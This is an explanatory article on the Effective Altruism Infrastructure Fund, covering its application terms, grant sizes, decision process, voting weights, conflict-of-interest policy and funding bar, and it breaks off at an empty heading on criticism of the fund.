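# The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund: how it takes applications, what it grants and how it judges proposals

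## The fund and its published terms for applicants

Effective altruism is a philosophy and a social movement whose followers try to use reason and evidence to do as much good as possible with their money and working lives. Their causes include global health, animal welfare and the reduction of catastrophic risks, such as those from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) makes grants to projects that build or support this movement. It is one of four funds within EA Funds, which collects donations and gives them to projects its fund managers choose. EA Funds belongs to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that also runs conferences, courses and an online forum for the movement.

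CEA founded EA Funds in 2017 and developed it largely while at the start-up incubator Y Combinator, according to *EA Funds organisational update* (2023). The two separated in 2020, though both remained projects of a larger charity group, Effective Ventures. In 2022, EA Funds moved more than $35 million through its four funds. The two organisations merged in 2025, as they had announced that April in *EA Funds and CEA are merging*.

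### What the fund supports

EAIF was formerly called the EA Meta Fund. In effective altruism, "meta" describes work that helps other charitable projects instead of helping people or animals directly. *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*, the fund's page on the EA Funds website, gives the fund's purpose as improving such projects' access to talent, capital and knowledge. The argument for funding this work is that it can multiply the effect of a donation. For example, if an organisation raises three dollars for effective charities with every dollar it spends, a gift to it does more for those charities than a direct gift would.

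EA Funds lists six kinds of project that the fund supports:

- work that brings more people into contact with the principles of effective altruism, or that develops, refines or presents them
- recruitment of talented people who can use their skills on important problems
- the building of a worldwide community whose members give these principles a central place in deciding how to do good
- research into priorities, either between causes or within one
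- fundraising and other support for highly effective projects
- community health, meaning healthy norms of discussion and help in resolving grievances

The grants that EA Funds features on the same page include support for a podcast about important problems, a stipend for the first paid chief executive of Effective Altruism Australia, and money for a mental-health programme for about 175 members of the movement.

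For most of EAIF's history, the fund most similar to it was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). *Get funding for your high-impact project*, the EA Funds page where applicants start, gives the LTFF's aim as addressing global catastrophic risks, especially from advanced AI and pandemics. EAIF, by contrast, funds a type of work that can serve any cause. A researcher who wanted a salary to study AI safety would go to the LTFF, and someone who wanted to run an introductory course on effective altruism would go to EAIF. Local groups could have fitted either fund. In EAIF's December 2021 payout report, a public account of the grants it made in a period, Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues planned for EAIF to evaluate all local groups, including those concerned only with existential risk, because they expected most of what they had learned about judging community building to apply whatever a group's subject.

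That boundary has since moved, because the LTFF's managers decided to step back and close their fund, as *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explained in August 2026. EA Funds' *Long-Term Future* now directs visitors to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. According to Lundin (2026), in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the successor concentrates on technical AI safety, AI governance and supporting work such as field-building, which means training people and starting organisations in a field. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* calls this supporting work "infrastructure" and puts typical grants at $10,000 to $150,000. EAIF still covers projects in every cause, so a proposed AI safety group could now fit the published scope of either fund. A project concerned only with AI probably fits the Transformative AI Fund better, particularly since EAIF adopted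 a "principles-first" strategy of supporting the general ideas of effective altruism over any one cause.

### How to apply

The funds share an application page, where applicants choose a fund. EA Funds accepts applications year-round from individuals, projects, non-profits and institutions, and estimates that applying takes less than an hour. The page's text predates August 2026, since it still includes the LTFF.

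In mid-2025, EA Funds asked applicants who wanted more than one fund to consider the same project to apply to each fund separately and include a note in the form's "Alternatives to funding" section. Grantable's *EA Infrastructure Fund Grant*, a commercial listing, preserves these instructions. The listing needs some care because its summary restricts the grant to applicants based in the United States or the United Kingdom, but according to the EA Funds text lower down, applicants need not be based in either.

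Eligibility has been broad throughout. *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime! (LTFF & EAIF only)* (June 2021) listed student scholarships, career exploration, local groups, entrepreneurial projects and payments to release academics from teaching as things that EAIF and the LTFF would fund. In the autumn of 2021 EA Funds offered grants to individuals, non-profit organisations, academic institutions and "other entities", and advised anyone unsure of their eligibility to apply. It added that some people had held back because they expected a refusal, then applied later and received money. By early 2025 *We fund outstanding projects focused on social impact*, then EA Funds' home page, described EAIF's usual grantees as organisations and early-stage projects, including speculative ones. The same page gave "fund managers' judgment" as the basis for EAIF's decisions and did not mention scientific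 evidence, which the global development fund also relied on.

In 2021, applicants could choose on the form whether EA Funds would write publicly about their grant, and EA Funds encouraged people who preferred private funding to apply. They could also ask for a quick answer, potentially within a few days. The current application page still lists both options in its frequently asked questions. In a later version of the form, however, EA Funds warned that its staff might be unable to meet an applicant's deadline and advised people with urgent requests to approach other funders as well. Max Daniel, who chaired EAIF in 2021, was fairly open to promising money some months ahead for projects with a distant start date, for instance where academic timetables required it. He preferred people to apply without worrying too much about whether their reason was convincing.

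In December 2021 Daniel and colleagues adopted a "tentative policy" that EAIF would not, by default, fund an organisation that held a grant from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder in the movement, and planned to seek another. They worried that the two funders' grants could add up to more than Open Philanthropy had deliberately chosen to give, and that the funders would duplicate each other's work. An organisation could still apply if it explained why past or future Open Philanthropy money could not cover the request. Good reasons were an unexpected opportunity that needed a modest grant quickly, or a purpose outside the activities that Open Philanthropy supported. The policy did not affect individuals.

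It may no longer apply. EAIF's own page, the list of questions on the application page and the instructions that Grantable copied in 2025 all omit it. The funding relationship has also changed. EAIF was seeking grants from Open Philanthropy in 2021, but by April 2025, as Caleb and colleagues noted, Open Philanthropy was paying towards EA Funds' running costs and not its grantmaking. However, the worry about double funding does not depend on who finances EAIF, so an organisation in this position would do well to include the explanation anyway.

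### Grant sizes and response times

EAIF considered applications in rounds until June 2021. *Apply to EA Funds now* (February 2021) set out three rounds a year, with decisions due 26 days after each deadline. Someone who just missed a deadline by applying on 8 March 2021 would have waited for the June round and received a decision by 9 July, about four months later, unless the fund agreed to treat the application as urgent.

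The June 2021 announcement replaced the rounds with rolling applications. EAIF and the LTFF aimed to evaluate most applications within 21 days of submission and all of them within 42. In a reply beneath *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime! (LTFF & EAIF only)*, EA Funds estimated that applicants would receive the money one to six weeks after the decision, typically three and a half, because it made payments in monthly batches. On those figures, a typical successful applicant would have had the money about six and a half weeks after applying, and a slow case could take twelve.

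EA Funds later loosened the target. It wrote on the application form that it aimed to answer most applications in three weeks and all of them in two months, but that an "unprecedentedly high load" was keeping it from doing so. In early 2025 it still said on its home page that it "usually granted" applications within 21 days, which leaves unclear whether applicants could expect a decision or a payment in that time. It kept the same wording in a version of the page published after a pause in grant processing that summer.

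The published grant sizes are hard to compare because some describe typical grants and others describe the limits of what is possible. They also usually apply to EA Funds as a whole rather than to EAIF alone. One exception is in *Ideas EAIF is excited to receive applications for*, where Harris (2024), writing as a manager of EAIF, said the fund would consider requests above $500,000 as well as requests below $10,000.

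| Date of the terms | Source | Grant size | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | *Apply to EA Funds now* | Minimum of $1,000, down from $10,000 | 26 days after a round's deadline |
| June 2021 | *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime! (LTFF & EAIF only)* | $1,000 to $500,000, or more in some cases | Most in 21 days, all in 42 |
| Autumn 2021 | EA Funds, application page | Typically $5,000 to $200,000 | Typically three weeks, at most six |
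| Undated, after 2021 | EA Funds' application form | – | Most in three weeks, all in two months, with a warning about low capacity |
| December 2024 | Harris | Above $500,000 and below $10,000 both possible | – |
| Early 2025 | EA Funds, home page | Usually $5,000 to $100,000 | "Usually granted within 21 days" |
| Mid-2025 | Grantable, copying the application page | Typically $5,000 to $200,000 | – |
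| After July 2025 | EA Funds, home page | Usually $5,000 to $100,000 | "Usually granted within 21 days", longer for applicants without charity status |
| Current application page, text from before August 2026 | EA Funds | $1,000 to $500,000 | No figure among the headline terms |

In mid-2025, EA Funds gave two different typical grant ranges, one on its home page and one in its application instructions. The current range of $1,000 to $500,000 matches the June 2021 limits, so it is not evidence that the usual grant has grown. The lack of a headline response time may be deliberate. When Lundin launched the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026, he declined to publish response times until his team could vouch for them. The old figure of 21 days is not a reliable basis for planning an application to EAIF.

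### The merger and the search for new leadership

Effective Ventures was winding down in 2025, so its projects needed new legal homes. In the merger announcement, Caleb and colleagues argued that EA Funds, which had two full-time employees and relied mostly on part-time contractors to evaluate grants, was more likely to survive inside CEA than alone. After the merger, fund managers continue to recommend grants, subject to a legal and administrative review within CEA, and money donated to one fund stays with that fund. Caleb and colleagues acknowledged that EAIF may receive proposals from projects that compete with CEA's own programmes, and that they could not entirely remove the risk of bias against those projects. The merger was planned for 1 July 2025, and CEA reported it complete in *Building sustainable momentum* (February 2026).

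Because of the move, Effective Ventures and CEA stopped processing new grant recommendations from 1 June to 31 July 2025. Fund managers kept evaluating applications, but due diligence (the checks a grant must pass before payment) and payments had to wait. EA Funds would wait until at least August to process anything submitted after 9 May. Under a further limit, which Grantable reproduces, individuals applying to EAIF (but not charities) could request money only for work up to 31 August 2025 and would have to apply again for any remaining period.

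When processing resumed, EA Funds announced that EAIF and the LTFF were prioritizing US 501(c)(3) non-profits and UK registered charities. Others could still apply but were advised to allow extra time. The current application page doesn't include this notice, so the priority has probably lapsed. Individuals may still be harder to fund than the open eligibility rules suggest. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, a departing LTFF manager wrote that grants to individuals were among those that were legally complex for CEA, the charity that also houses EAIF, and that took up disproportionate time. The manager added that CEA and EA Funds were working on better procedures.

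Loïc Watine became director of EA Funds in January 2026 and began giving each fund full-time leadership, following the example of the Animal Welfare Fund, whose recent growth Lundin attributes mainly to its director becoming full-time. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) opened the search for a Head of EAIF in April. Its first listing, *Head of the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*, had a deadline of 23 April, which CEA then extended to 3 May. The new head would find and evaluate grants, set the fund's strategy, raise money from donors and hire staff, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Head of the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*. They would also oversee CEA's separate grants for community building. The board still listed the job in the summer, and later alongside a course due to start on 7 December.

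As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that a Head of EAIF had been appointed. The job advertisement may be out of date, but the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Meet the team* page, in a version from the second half of the year, also lists no one in the role, although it includes Watine, the Animal Welfare Fund's staff and the head of the Transformative AI Fund. The last fund managers EAIF publicly named were Harri Besceli and Jamie Harris, in *Marginal Funding at EAIF* (Besceli, 2025), published that November. Harris now leads CEA's online courses. Besceli is not on the staff page but could still be a fund manager, since many have worked as part-time contractors. Decisions presumably still begin with a fund manager's recommendation and then go through CEA's review, but applicants cannot tell from public sources who that fund manager will be.

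## How fund managers say an application is decided

In 2024, EA Funds staff described the general stages of an application to their funds:

1. EA Funds assigns the application to a fund manager.
2. That manager evaluates it, often exchanging questions with the applicant and checking references.
3. The fund's other managers vote.
4. The fund's chair reviews the evaluation.
5. External advisers review the application.
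6. The chair gives the applicant a decision, which still depends on a legal review.

Most of the public detail about these stages comes from an email by Michael Aird, a guest manager at EAIF in 2021. He was answering questions from a member of the public, who posted his reply beneath *EA Infrastructure Fund: Ask us anything!* (2021), a question session the fund's managers held that June. The email is undated, but Aird probably wrote it in late 2021, since he treated year-round applications as normal and mentioned guest managers from "earlier this year". His figures are his own estimates.

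### Evaluation by the primary investigator

The manager who receives an application is its primary investigator and leads the evaluation and recommends a decision. EAIF had adopted this arrangement by mid-2021, along with other practices that it took largely from the LTFF. One to three colleagues gave the investigator additional input, so not every manager had to review every application. The role still existed in 2024, when Tom Barnes, another EAIF manager, apologised for a delayed application and wrote that, as its primary investigator, he should have evaluated it and reached a final recommendation sooner.

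Many applications get a desk rejection, which means they are refused after a first reading without a full evaluation. EAIF desk-rejected 93 of the 266 applications it received between June 2023 and March 2024, according to EA Funds' payout report of May 2024. It is unclear who makes these rejections. When Aird's correspondent asked whether a primary investigator could reject an application alone, Aird described only the vote.

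In October 2021 Aird, posting as MichaelA, encouraged people to apply with rough plans. *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds* (MichaelA, 2021) described an application as the start of a "dialogue": applicants could leave some questions open, and a manager who found the idea promising would probably ask for more detail. The following April he added a warning beneath the post that EAIF might quickly reject an application if the project's scope, steps or theory of change (how its activities are meant to produce their effect) were not clear enough. The warning probably deserves more weight than the encouragement, given how many applications EAIF later refused at first reading.

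Aird estimated that evaluation took about one hour for every $10,000 granted, so a $250,000 grant, a size he had recommended twice, would take about 25 hours. He had not checked the figure but was fairly sure of its order of magnitude. He was uneasy about this rate when he joined but came to think it made sense. Managers spent longer on larger requests, on complex plans or unfamiliar fields, and on projects that could do a lot of harm as well as a lot of good. In the June 2021 session, another manager estimated that he could approve funding for a supervised research project in two hours, spending half an hour with the applicant, half an hour with the mentor and an hour on other work.

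Barnes, Linch and calebp (2024) took a second round of public questions in *EA Infrastructure Fund Ask Us Anything (January 2024)*. Linch is Linchuan Zhang, who worked full-time at EA Funds, and calebp is Caleb Parikh, then EAIF's interim chair. Barnes said he sometimes evaluated a grant "in reverse". He read about the project and wrote down roughly what he would pay for work of that kind before looking at the budget, which kept the applicant's figure from influencing his estimate.

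### Outside opinions

Aird guessed that managers consulted about three outside people, on average, for each grant they approved. They sometimes consulted nobody and often consulted more than five people. Managers chose people who could help with whatever the managers were most unsure about, and asked them to keep the application confidential.

Applicants can influence this stage through the references they list. In 2021 EA Funds asked for references on the form but did not require applicants to clear them in advance. Barnes later said that leaving out references was a mistake, because managers then struggle to verify an applicant's claims. Parikh added that people inside the effective altruism community, or with credentials that are easy to assess, often take much less time to evaluate than strangers. He thought, however, that funding only insiders would probably harm the community in the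 long run. References therefore probably matter most for applicants whom the managers don't know.

According to Aird, EAIF's formal advisers had a smaller role. Most contributed to perhaps a tenth of evaluations, usually briefly. Nicole Ross, the exception, checked recommended grants for possible problems before EAIF made them. Her checks rarely changed a decision but sometimes led to further discussion with the applicant.

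### The vote

Once the primary investigator put a grant to the vote, the other managers had five days to respond by default, or less if the grant was urgent. EAIF approved the grant if the weighted average of the scores exceeded a threshold. By default, the primary investigator's score counted twice and everyone else's counted once. If *p* is the primary investigator's score and *v*₁ to *v*ₙ are the scores of *n* other voters, then:

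**average = (2*p* + *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ) / (2 + *n*)**

Suppose the investigator, whose score counts twice, gives +4 and one colleague gives +1. The average is (8 + 1) / 3 = 3.0. If the investigator gives +1 and the colleague gives +4, the average is (2 + 4) / 3 = 2.0. The same two opinions can lead to different outcomes, depending on which manager received the application.

Aird gave neither the scale nor the threshold, so the table uses figures, for illustration, from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), a related fund whose team had previously made grants through the LTFF. According to the ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, its managers score applications from −5 to +5 and approve those whose average is above a threshold "likely set to between 2.5 and 3". The table applies EAIF's double weighting to these figures and shows the lowest whole-number score from a single colleague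 that would be enough for approval.

| Primary investigator's score | Colleague's score needed, threshold 2.5 | Colleague's score needed, threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | −2 | 0 |
| +4 | 0 | +2 |
| +3 | +2 | +4 |
| +2 | +4 | No score is enough |
| +1 | No score is enough | No score is enough |

This matters because, in Aird's experience, usually only about two people voted. If he was including the primary investigator, that person's score made up two-thirds of the result. An application would be rejected if the investigator was lukewarm, whatever the colleague thought. An enthusiastic investigator would need only a neutral or mildly favourable score from the colleague, who could block the grant only by scoring it well below the investigator's score. If Aird meant two voters besides the investigator, the investigator's share was half.

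Aird also reported that the final decision was usually the one the primary investigator had recommended. The weighting is one likely reason. EAIF also kept the evaluation and the managers' discussion of each application in a shared document, so colleagues may have agreed with the primary investigator or deferred to them as the person who had done the work. His account doesn't show which explanation is right, but either way the applicant depends heavily on one person's assessment.

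A score may also mean different things to different managers. In the June 2021 session, Michelle Hutchinson, one of EAIF's managers, preferred to think of the fund as a group of people with differing and changing views about how to improve the world. She thought it unhelpful to treat it as a cohesive whole with a specific bar. Max Daniel worried that EAIF might turn down a highly valuable project because of the fund's limited capacity and, in particular, the way it combined managers' opinions.

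### Conflicts of interest

EA Funds released a working version of its internal conflict-of-interest policy, probably in 2021 or 2022. The policy defines a conflict as any relationship that could seriously bias a manager's judgement, or appear to, such as a romance, close friendship, close working relationship or shared home. The manager must tell the fund's chair about the conflict but does not have to say what type of relationship it is. By default, the manager then withdraws from the discussion and the vote, and gives up access to the evaluation document so that colleagues can write freely.

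A recused manager can still contribute as an informal reference. For example, a manager who is a close friend of an applicant may send comments to the primary investigator, who decides how to take them into account. If nobody else can judge a proposal well, EA Funds first considers sending it to another good grantmaker. If that doesn't work, the chair and the director discuss the case, and EA Funds prefers to have someone with a conflict evaluate the proposal than to have no evaluation. Managers do not have to disclose recusals in payout reports, so outsiders cannot count them.

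Applications from CEA raise a larger problem. Before the merger, EA Funds said on a help page that EAIF had funded CEA's general operations and specific projects, notably its Community Building Grants programme. CEA applied through the normal public procedure, and managers closely associated with an applicant could not advocate for the grant. At that time, EA Funds could describe EAIF's managers as independent of Effective Ventures.

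EAIF is now part of CEA, so that separation no longer exists. Caleb and colleagues dealt with the most obvious conflict in April 2025 by ruling out EA Funds grants for CEA's operating costs. They still allowed grants that overlap with CEA's other grantmaking, including Community Building Grants.

Recusal helps less when an applicant competes with CEA. An older CEA policy for its funds guarded against favouritism by barring managers from proposing or deciding on a grant to their own employer, though they could argue against it. The risk here is instead that a manager employed by CEA would undervalue a rival's proposal. EA Funds' working policy defines conflicts broadly enough that it might cover this case, but both of its worked examples concern managers' friends or housemates. If it did apply, every manager employed by CEA might have to withdraw, leaving nobody in the fund to decide.

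### Changing the amount or the fund

EAIF's managers can offer a grant that differs from the request. In October 2021 MichaelA wrote that EA Funds approved many applications for less than the applicant asked for and some for more. If a pilot looked better than a full project, managers would probably suggest the pilot instead of refusing. He advised applicants to set out several options, such as $3,000 for a laptop and a further purpose that would justify $10,000. People without a firm plan could ask for a few weeks' pay to develop one.

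Offering applicants more than they requested made particular sense in 2021, when EAIF's managers thought they had plenty of money and too few strong proposals. By January 2024 money was short, and Barnes and colleagues warned that many great projects were getting too little or none as a result. Applicants today can't count on a manager increasing a modest request.

Applications could also move between funds. According to Aird's post, applicants unsure whether to choose EAIF or the LTFF needed to spend no more than five minutes deciding. If they chose the wrong fund, its chair would pass the application to the other one. If the application suited both, it probably did not matter which fund evaluated it.

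Moving a grant after evaluation was harder. In 2021 a commenter suggested that EAIF could still evaluate projects that suited the LTFF better, but pay for them with LTFF money after a quick check with the LTFF's managers. Daniel doubted that the check would be quick, because he would want to examine any grant sent to him, and in perhaps half of cases that would take at least another hour. Managers of the two funds might also disagree about the grant, and the extra step would delay payment.

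This advice is out of date because the funds now take separate applications and the LTFF has closed. EAIF may still pass AI projects to the Transformative AI Fund, but applicants can't count on it.

### Noise and reapplying

In January 2024 Barnes called the application process "extremely noisy", meaning that chance differences between evaluations can change the result. He said that a single funding decision, like the outcome of a job application, gives only limited evidence about the quality of a proposal. He worried that people read too much into a rejection, especially when they had come close to being funded, and he thought the same caution applied to success. But he did not think rejections were meaningless, or that EAIF should fund every project.

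Daniel had given a similar explanation in 2021. He said large disagreements within EAIF were not uncommon, and compared grantmaking with hiring and with predicting which start-ups will succeed, where experienced people also often disagree. The voting rule makes decisions more random, since an application close to the threshold can pass or fail depending on who investigates it. EAIF may reduce this effect if it assigns applications to the managers who know most about the subject.

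More discussion might make decisions more consistent, but managers disagreed about whether it was worth their time. Some LTFF managers had found it very helpful to talk through disagreements, while Daniel leaned towards doing less of it. Another EAIF manager argued in the June 2021 session that more than half of his impact as a grantmaker came from the best quarter of his grants, so he would rather spend time improving those than deciding marginal cases more consistently. That may be a sensible use of a manager's time, but it means applicants near the bar still face inconsistent decisions.

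EAIF also had few ways to measure its errors. Aird made forecasts about most of the grants he recommended, to check later, but he believed that most of his colleagues did not. Barnes said in 2024 that the fund had no process for evaluating past grants. However, grantees filled in a short report after six months, and managers could compare results with the original plan when a grantee applied for renewal. None of these methods would show whether EAIF had rejected a good project.

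In April 2022 Aird suggested that applicants get comments from knowledgeable people who were less busy than the fund's managers before applying. An applicant refused without feedback could rethink the project, seek advice elsewhere and submit a new version.

### What is confirmed for 2025 and 2026

Recent evidence is strongest for the beginning and end of this process. The managers' recommendations and the legal review both continued after the merger, and Caleb and colleagues described the legal review as similar to the one at Effective Ventures. EA Funds' *Evaluation Process Update*, published after the 2025 pause, still described EAIF's decisions as based on the managers' judgment. In November 2026, EA Funds still listed four advisers to EAIF, including Ross, but didn't say what they do.

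The public evidence for the rest of the process is older. The latest evidence for the primary investigator's role, the vote by colleagues and the chair's review is from 2024. The evidence for the double weighting, the five-day vote and the figures on outside consultation is Aird's email from about 2021. The chair's review is especially uncertain because EAIF currently has no publicly named head, and a new head could change any of these steps.

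## What fund managers look for in a proposal

### Hits-based giving

EAIF's managers have sometimes funded projects that they thought would probably disappoint. In EA Funds' payout report *May 2021* (2021), Buck Shlegeris recommended $30,000 for a new YouTube channel, Rational Animations, although he thought it would most likely never produce much strong content. He thought the channel had enough chance of improving to be worth trying, and the creators would gain experience making videos either way.

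Grantmakers call this hits-based giving. They accept that many grants will achieve little because a few may achieve a great deal. Open Philanthropy popularised the term in a 2016 essay that compared philanthropy with venture capital, where a few very successful investments can make up for many failures. EAIF's managers have used it too. In the May 2021 report, Max Daniel applied it to a $25,000 grant for a children's book about human progress. He thought there was a significant chance that the author would never finish the book or that it would get very little attention, but that the chance of a big success was large enough to justify the money. In January 2024, Caleb Parikh referred to EAIF's "hits-based strategy".

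Suppose a fund can afford ten grants of equal size. A safe grant always produces 3 units of value, while a risky grant has a 10% chance of producing 50 units and otherwise produces nothing.

- Ten safe grants produce 10 × 3 = **30 units**.
- Ten risky grants produce 10 × 0.10 × 50 = **50 units** on average.

The risky grants are better on average as long as each has more than a 6% chance of success. However, if each has a 10% chance, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten fail. The result also depends on the manager's estimates. If the true chance of success is 5%, the risky grants produce only 25 units on average. They also average 25 units if the chance of success is 10% but each grant has a 10% chance of doing 25 units of harm.

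Managers take fewer of these risks when money is short. Parikh said in January 2024 that EAIF had spent the previous three months moving towards grants it felt more confident in, mainly for that reason. Harris wrote in December 2024 that a very large potential benefit could make an application more promising but was not required.

### The main criteria

Harris also gave the simplest account of a strong application. It needs a great idea (one with a promising theory of change and good expected cost-effectiveness) and evidence that the applicants are likely to carry it out well. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2026) gave similar criteria in its advertisement for a Head of EAIF, who would assess theories of change, the strength of teams and expected impact. The criteria will therefore probably stay the same after the change of leadership, but EAIF may prioritise different types of project,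 because CEA is leaving that choice largely to the new head.

In the January 2024 session, Tom Barnes listed an unclear theory of change among applicants' less obvious mistakes, and said he very rarely thought an applicant had considered the path to impact too much. An unclear theory of change can count against a proposal even in areas where EAIF has asked for proposals. Harris's post invited projects to improve "epistemics", meaning how people in the movement reason and form beliefs. When a commenter doubted that small projects of this kind achieved much, Harris defended the idea but admitted that he might find some applicants' theories of change confusing and not want to fund them.

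Managers estimate cost-effectiveness roughly. Barnes gave the example of a $1,000 grant that persuades one person earning $50,000 a year to give 1% of their salary to effective charities for ten years. The charities receive $5,000, or five times the cost, though Barnes warned that such figures often need a large discount. Daniel made a rough estimate for the children's book, but only to check whether it could plausibly compete with established organisations. He would not generally have made a grant based on such a calculation alone. In the June 2021 *EA Infrastructure Fund* session, Michelle Hutchinson said she most often compared grants with the lives the same money could save through anti-malaria bednets.

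To judge a team, Harris asked established projects for their results so far and new projects for signs of relevant skills and achievements. Parikh had learned that people generally do worse than they expect in areas where they have little experience. He had also come to care more about professionalism, because ambitious but unreliable grantees caused problems that were easy to overlook.

Managers also consider what would happen without the grant, although Harris's short definition does not mention this. Parikh sometimes thought it was worth encouraging people to take a job at an established organisation, even if their own project was good enough to fund.

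This question also helps explain why student stipends faced a fairly high bar, according to a fund manager in about 2021. Students can often get scholarships elsewhere, from funders who look for some of the same qualities as EAIF. Degrees also take a long time, and much of the work may serve mainly to earn a qualification. The manager saw a stronger case for students who could do valuable work during the degree, for example on AI safety. EAIF did make exceptions, including a 2021 grant of $88,557 to a doctoral student at Oxford who was writing about the ethics of the long-term future. It expected most of the benefit to come from his training rather than the thesis.

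Managers also look for possible harm. In the June 2021 session, one estimated that 5% to 20% of applications, excluding desk rejections, would make the world worse if funded, but that manager rejected far more projects for lack of a major benefit than for fear of accidental harm. In a separate answer, a manager said it could be unhealthy for the movement to pay people to struggle at research that did not suit them. In 2024, Parikh raised concerns about housing many junior people together while they worked on difficult problems. Such projects could damage their mental health or attract bad press, so he wanted to see professional handling of incidents and a good record of participants moving into valuable jobs.

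Proposals don't need to be long or polished. In January 2024 EA Funds recommended 2,000 to 5,000 characters in total, with a maximum of 10,000, and asked applicants to be honest about weaknesses. Barnes preferred that applicants without a track record in a field say so directly rather than fill the space with irrelevant information.

### Three decisions from 2021

The reasons that managers published in the May 2021 report show that they did not apply these criteria as a checklist.

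The Czech Association for Effective Altruism received two grants, of $30,000 and $25,000. The larger one paid two people half-time for six months to raise funds, plan strategy and help new projects start. Shlegeris described it as a gamble on the association. He thought it would succeed if the association ran many interesting projects that it would not have run otherwise, and if the people involved learned from them. A strong recommendation from someone he trusted made him more enthusiastic. The smaller grant was for building partnerships with Czech organisations. Shlegeris wasn't sure how this would lead to any particular exciting result, but the association was surprisingly well connected and the cost was small. A manager today might not accept such a vague theory of change.

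The Effective Institutions Project asked for $70,000, mostly to pay one of its leaders, Ian David Moss. EAIF granted $20,417 for three to four months of part-time work, mainly on a framework for identifying the world's most important institutions. Daniel thought the project needed to meet an unusually high bar because it was trying to establish a new field, and a mediocre early effort could discourage better people from entering. He also found the group hard to judge. It had published little, partly because volunteers ran it, and its members had different intellectual backgrounds from EAIF's managers. People who knew its work well were mostly positive, but their opinions did not settle his main doubts. He recommended a smaller grant partly because he worried about wrongly rejecting a good team. The smaller grant's main risk was that EAIF would learn too little from it to judge the next application.

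EAIF granted $248,300 to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. About half paid for nine interns, mainly to train them. Hutchinson was encouraged by a former trainee who had gone on to other research jobs and thought she would probably not have become a full-time researcher in effective altruism without the organisation. Hutchinson's main reservation was that few of its staff had long experience of this type of research, though senior staff readily commented on others' work and the organisation planned to find outside mentors. The other half paid for research on the movement's strategy, including surveys of the public. EAIF's managers disagreed about whether the organisations that would use the surveys should commission them instead, since they would then be more likely to act on the results. The managers approved the request partly because local groups could also benefit and usually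 had little money.

Daniel's decision is probably the most useful to an applicant with an unproven project. EAIF wanted a limited piece of work that could change its mind, and it did not need to believe that the group would succeed. Ben Kuhn, a guest manager, took the same approach with Giving Green, which recommends climate charities. He had serious reservations about its research, so he recommended $50,000 for one researcher and made funding for a second conditional on a convincing improvement, which he thought was about 30% likely.

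### The principles-first strategy

A strong project must also fit the fund's scope, which EAIF narrowed after 2023. *EA Infrastructure Fund's Plan to Focus on Principles-First EA* (Zhang, Parikh and Barnes, 2023) acknowledged that the fund had a "somewhat scattershot focus". It had supported local groups and podcasts, but also AI safety retreats and early-stage global health projects. This made it hard for donors to tell whether the fund was doing well, and managers had to compare, for example, a career spent helping people today with one spent protecting future generations.

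Under the new strategy, EAIF would support research that helps people choose between causes, communities committed to doing as much good as possible for everyone, and tools or services that help with either. Parikh hoped that more people would use the principles of effective altruism in major life decisions, and that more could explain the main disagreements between causes. EAIF planned to begin a trial in the second quarter of 2024. Later that year, the team said in *Brief updates on EAIF* that it was happy with the strategy and had no current plans to clarify it further.

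The plan excluded much of AI safety field-building, including local AI safety groups and introductory websites about AI safety. Zhang and colleagues directed people doing such work to the LTFF. A group for professionals in a technology hub could receive EAIF money if it discussed effective altruism broadly, but not if it became mostly about AI safety. This reversed EAIF's 2021 intention to evaluate all local groups, whatever their cause.

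In practice the boundary has been less strict. Harris told applicants in December 2024 that they did not need to be fully principles-first, and in a comment he included AI safety among the communities that could qualify "to varying degrees". According to Besceli, 6% of the money EAIF granted in 2024 went to community building for particular causes or career paths. In spring 2025 the fund's *EAIF is now more funding constrained* described a grant of $393,510 to an unnamed organisation whose former participants had published AI alignment papers at leading conferences.

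An AI safety programme has a better case for EAIF funding if it also teaches participants to compare causes or reason well. One that only trains AI safety researchers would probably do better to apply to the Transformative AI Fund.

### How the funding bar moves

The funding bar is the level of expected value that a proposal must reach, and it normally falls when a fund has more money. *What do Marginal Grants at EAIF Look Like?* (Linch, October 2023) illustrates this for donors with fictional grants based on real ones. Each row of its table gives examples of the additional grants EAIF might make if it raised a given amount over six months.

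| Money raised | Examples of additional grants |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | An established podcast covering several causes ($25,000); a biology PhD student's month at a US think tank ($6,000) |
| $1 million | A group for professionals in a US technology hub ($45,000); a national coordinator in Colombia ($12,000) |
| $5 million | A new fundraising organisation in Singapore for global health charities ($170,000); a shared workspace in a European city ($15,000) |
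| $10 million | A research organisation that compares causes ($500,000); conference software ($120,000) |

Linch advised applicants not to redesign their projects to look like the higher-priority examples, because a project's success depends partly on how well it suits the person running it. The examples also went out of date quickly. In October, the PhD student's visit was among the best uses of EAIF's first $100,000, but in December the principles-first plan, which Linch co-wrote, put it outside the fund's scope. The research organisation, which had needed the highest level of funding, was within scope.

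The bar has depended on more than the amount of money available. In 2021 managers had plenty of money but were unsure where to set a minimum. Daniel could imagine a reasonable strategy under which EAIF would have made fewer than five grants in a round where it made 26. Between May and August that year, EAIF accepted 71% of applications, excluding desk rejections and withdrawals. For June 2023 to March 2024, when money was short, EA Funds reported an acceptance rate of 28.3%, again excluding desk rejections. Applications in the two periods may have differed in quality, so the fall in the acceptance rate is not an exact measure of how much the bar changed.

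By late 2024 the fund was no longer short of money, but in *EAIF isn't currently funding constrained* (2024) it still described its bar as higher than in previous years. It would probably have rejected some projects it had funded before. Harris said that December that a strong application within scope would not fail for lack of money, but selection was still strict.

Money became a constraint again in spring 2025, partly because Open Philanthropy had withdrawn from some areas and more organisations were turning to EAIF. The fund said it had raised its bar only slightly and could still support strong applications. In November 2025 Besceli estimated that EAIF needed another $1.9 million to maintain its level of grantmaking in 2026. He expected the mix of project types to stay roughly the same whether the fund gave away $1 million or $4 million.

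### Criticism of the fund's scope and viewpoint

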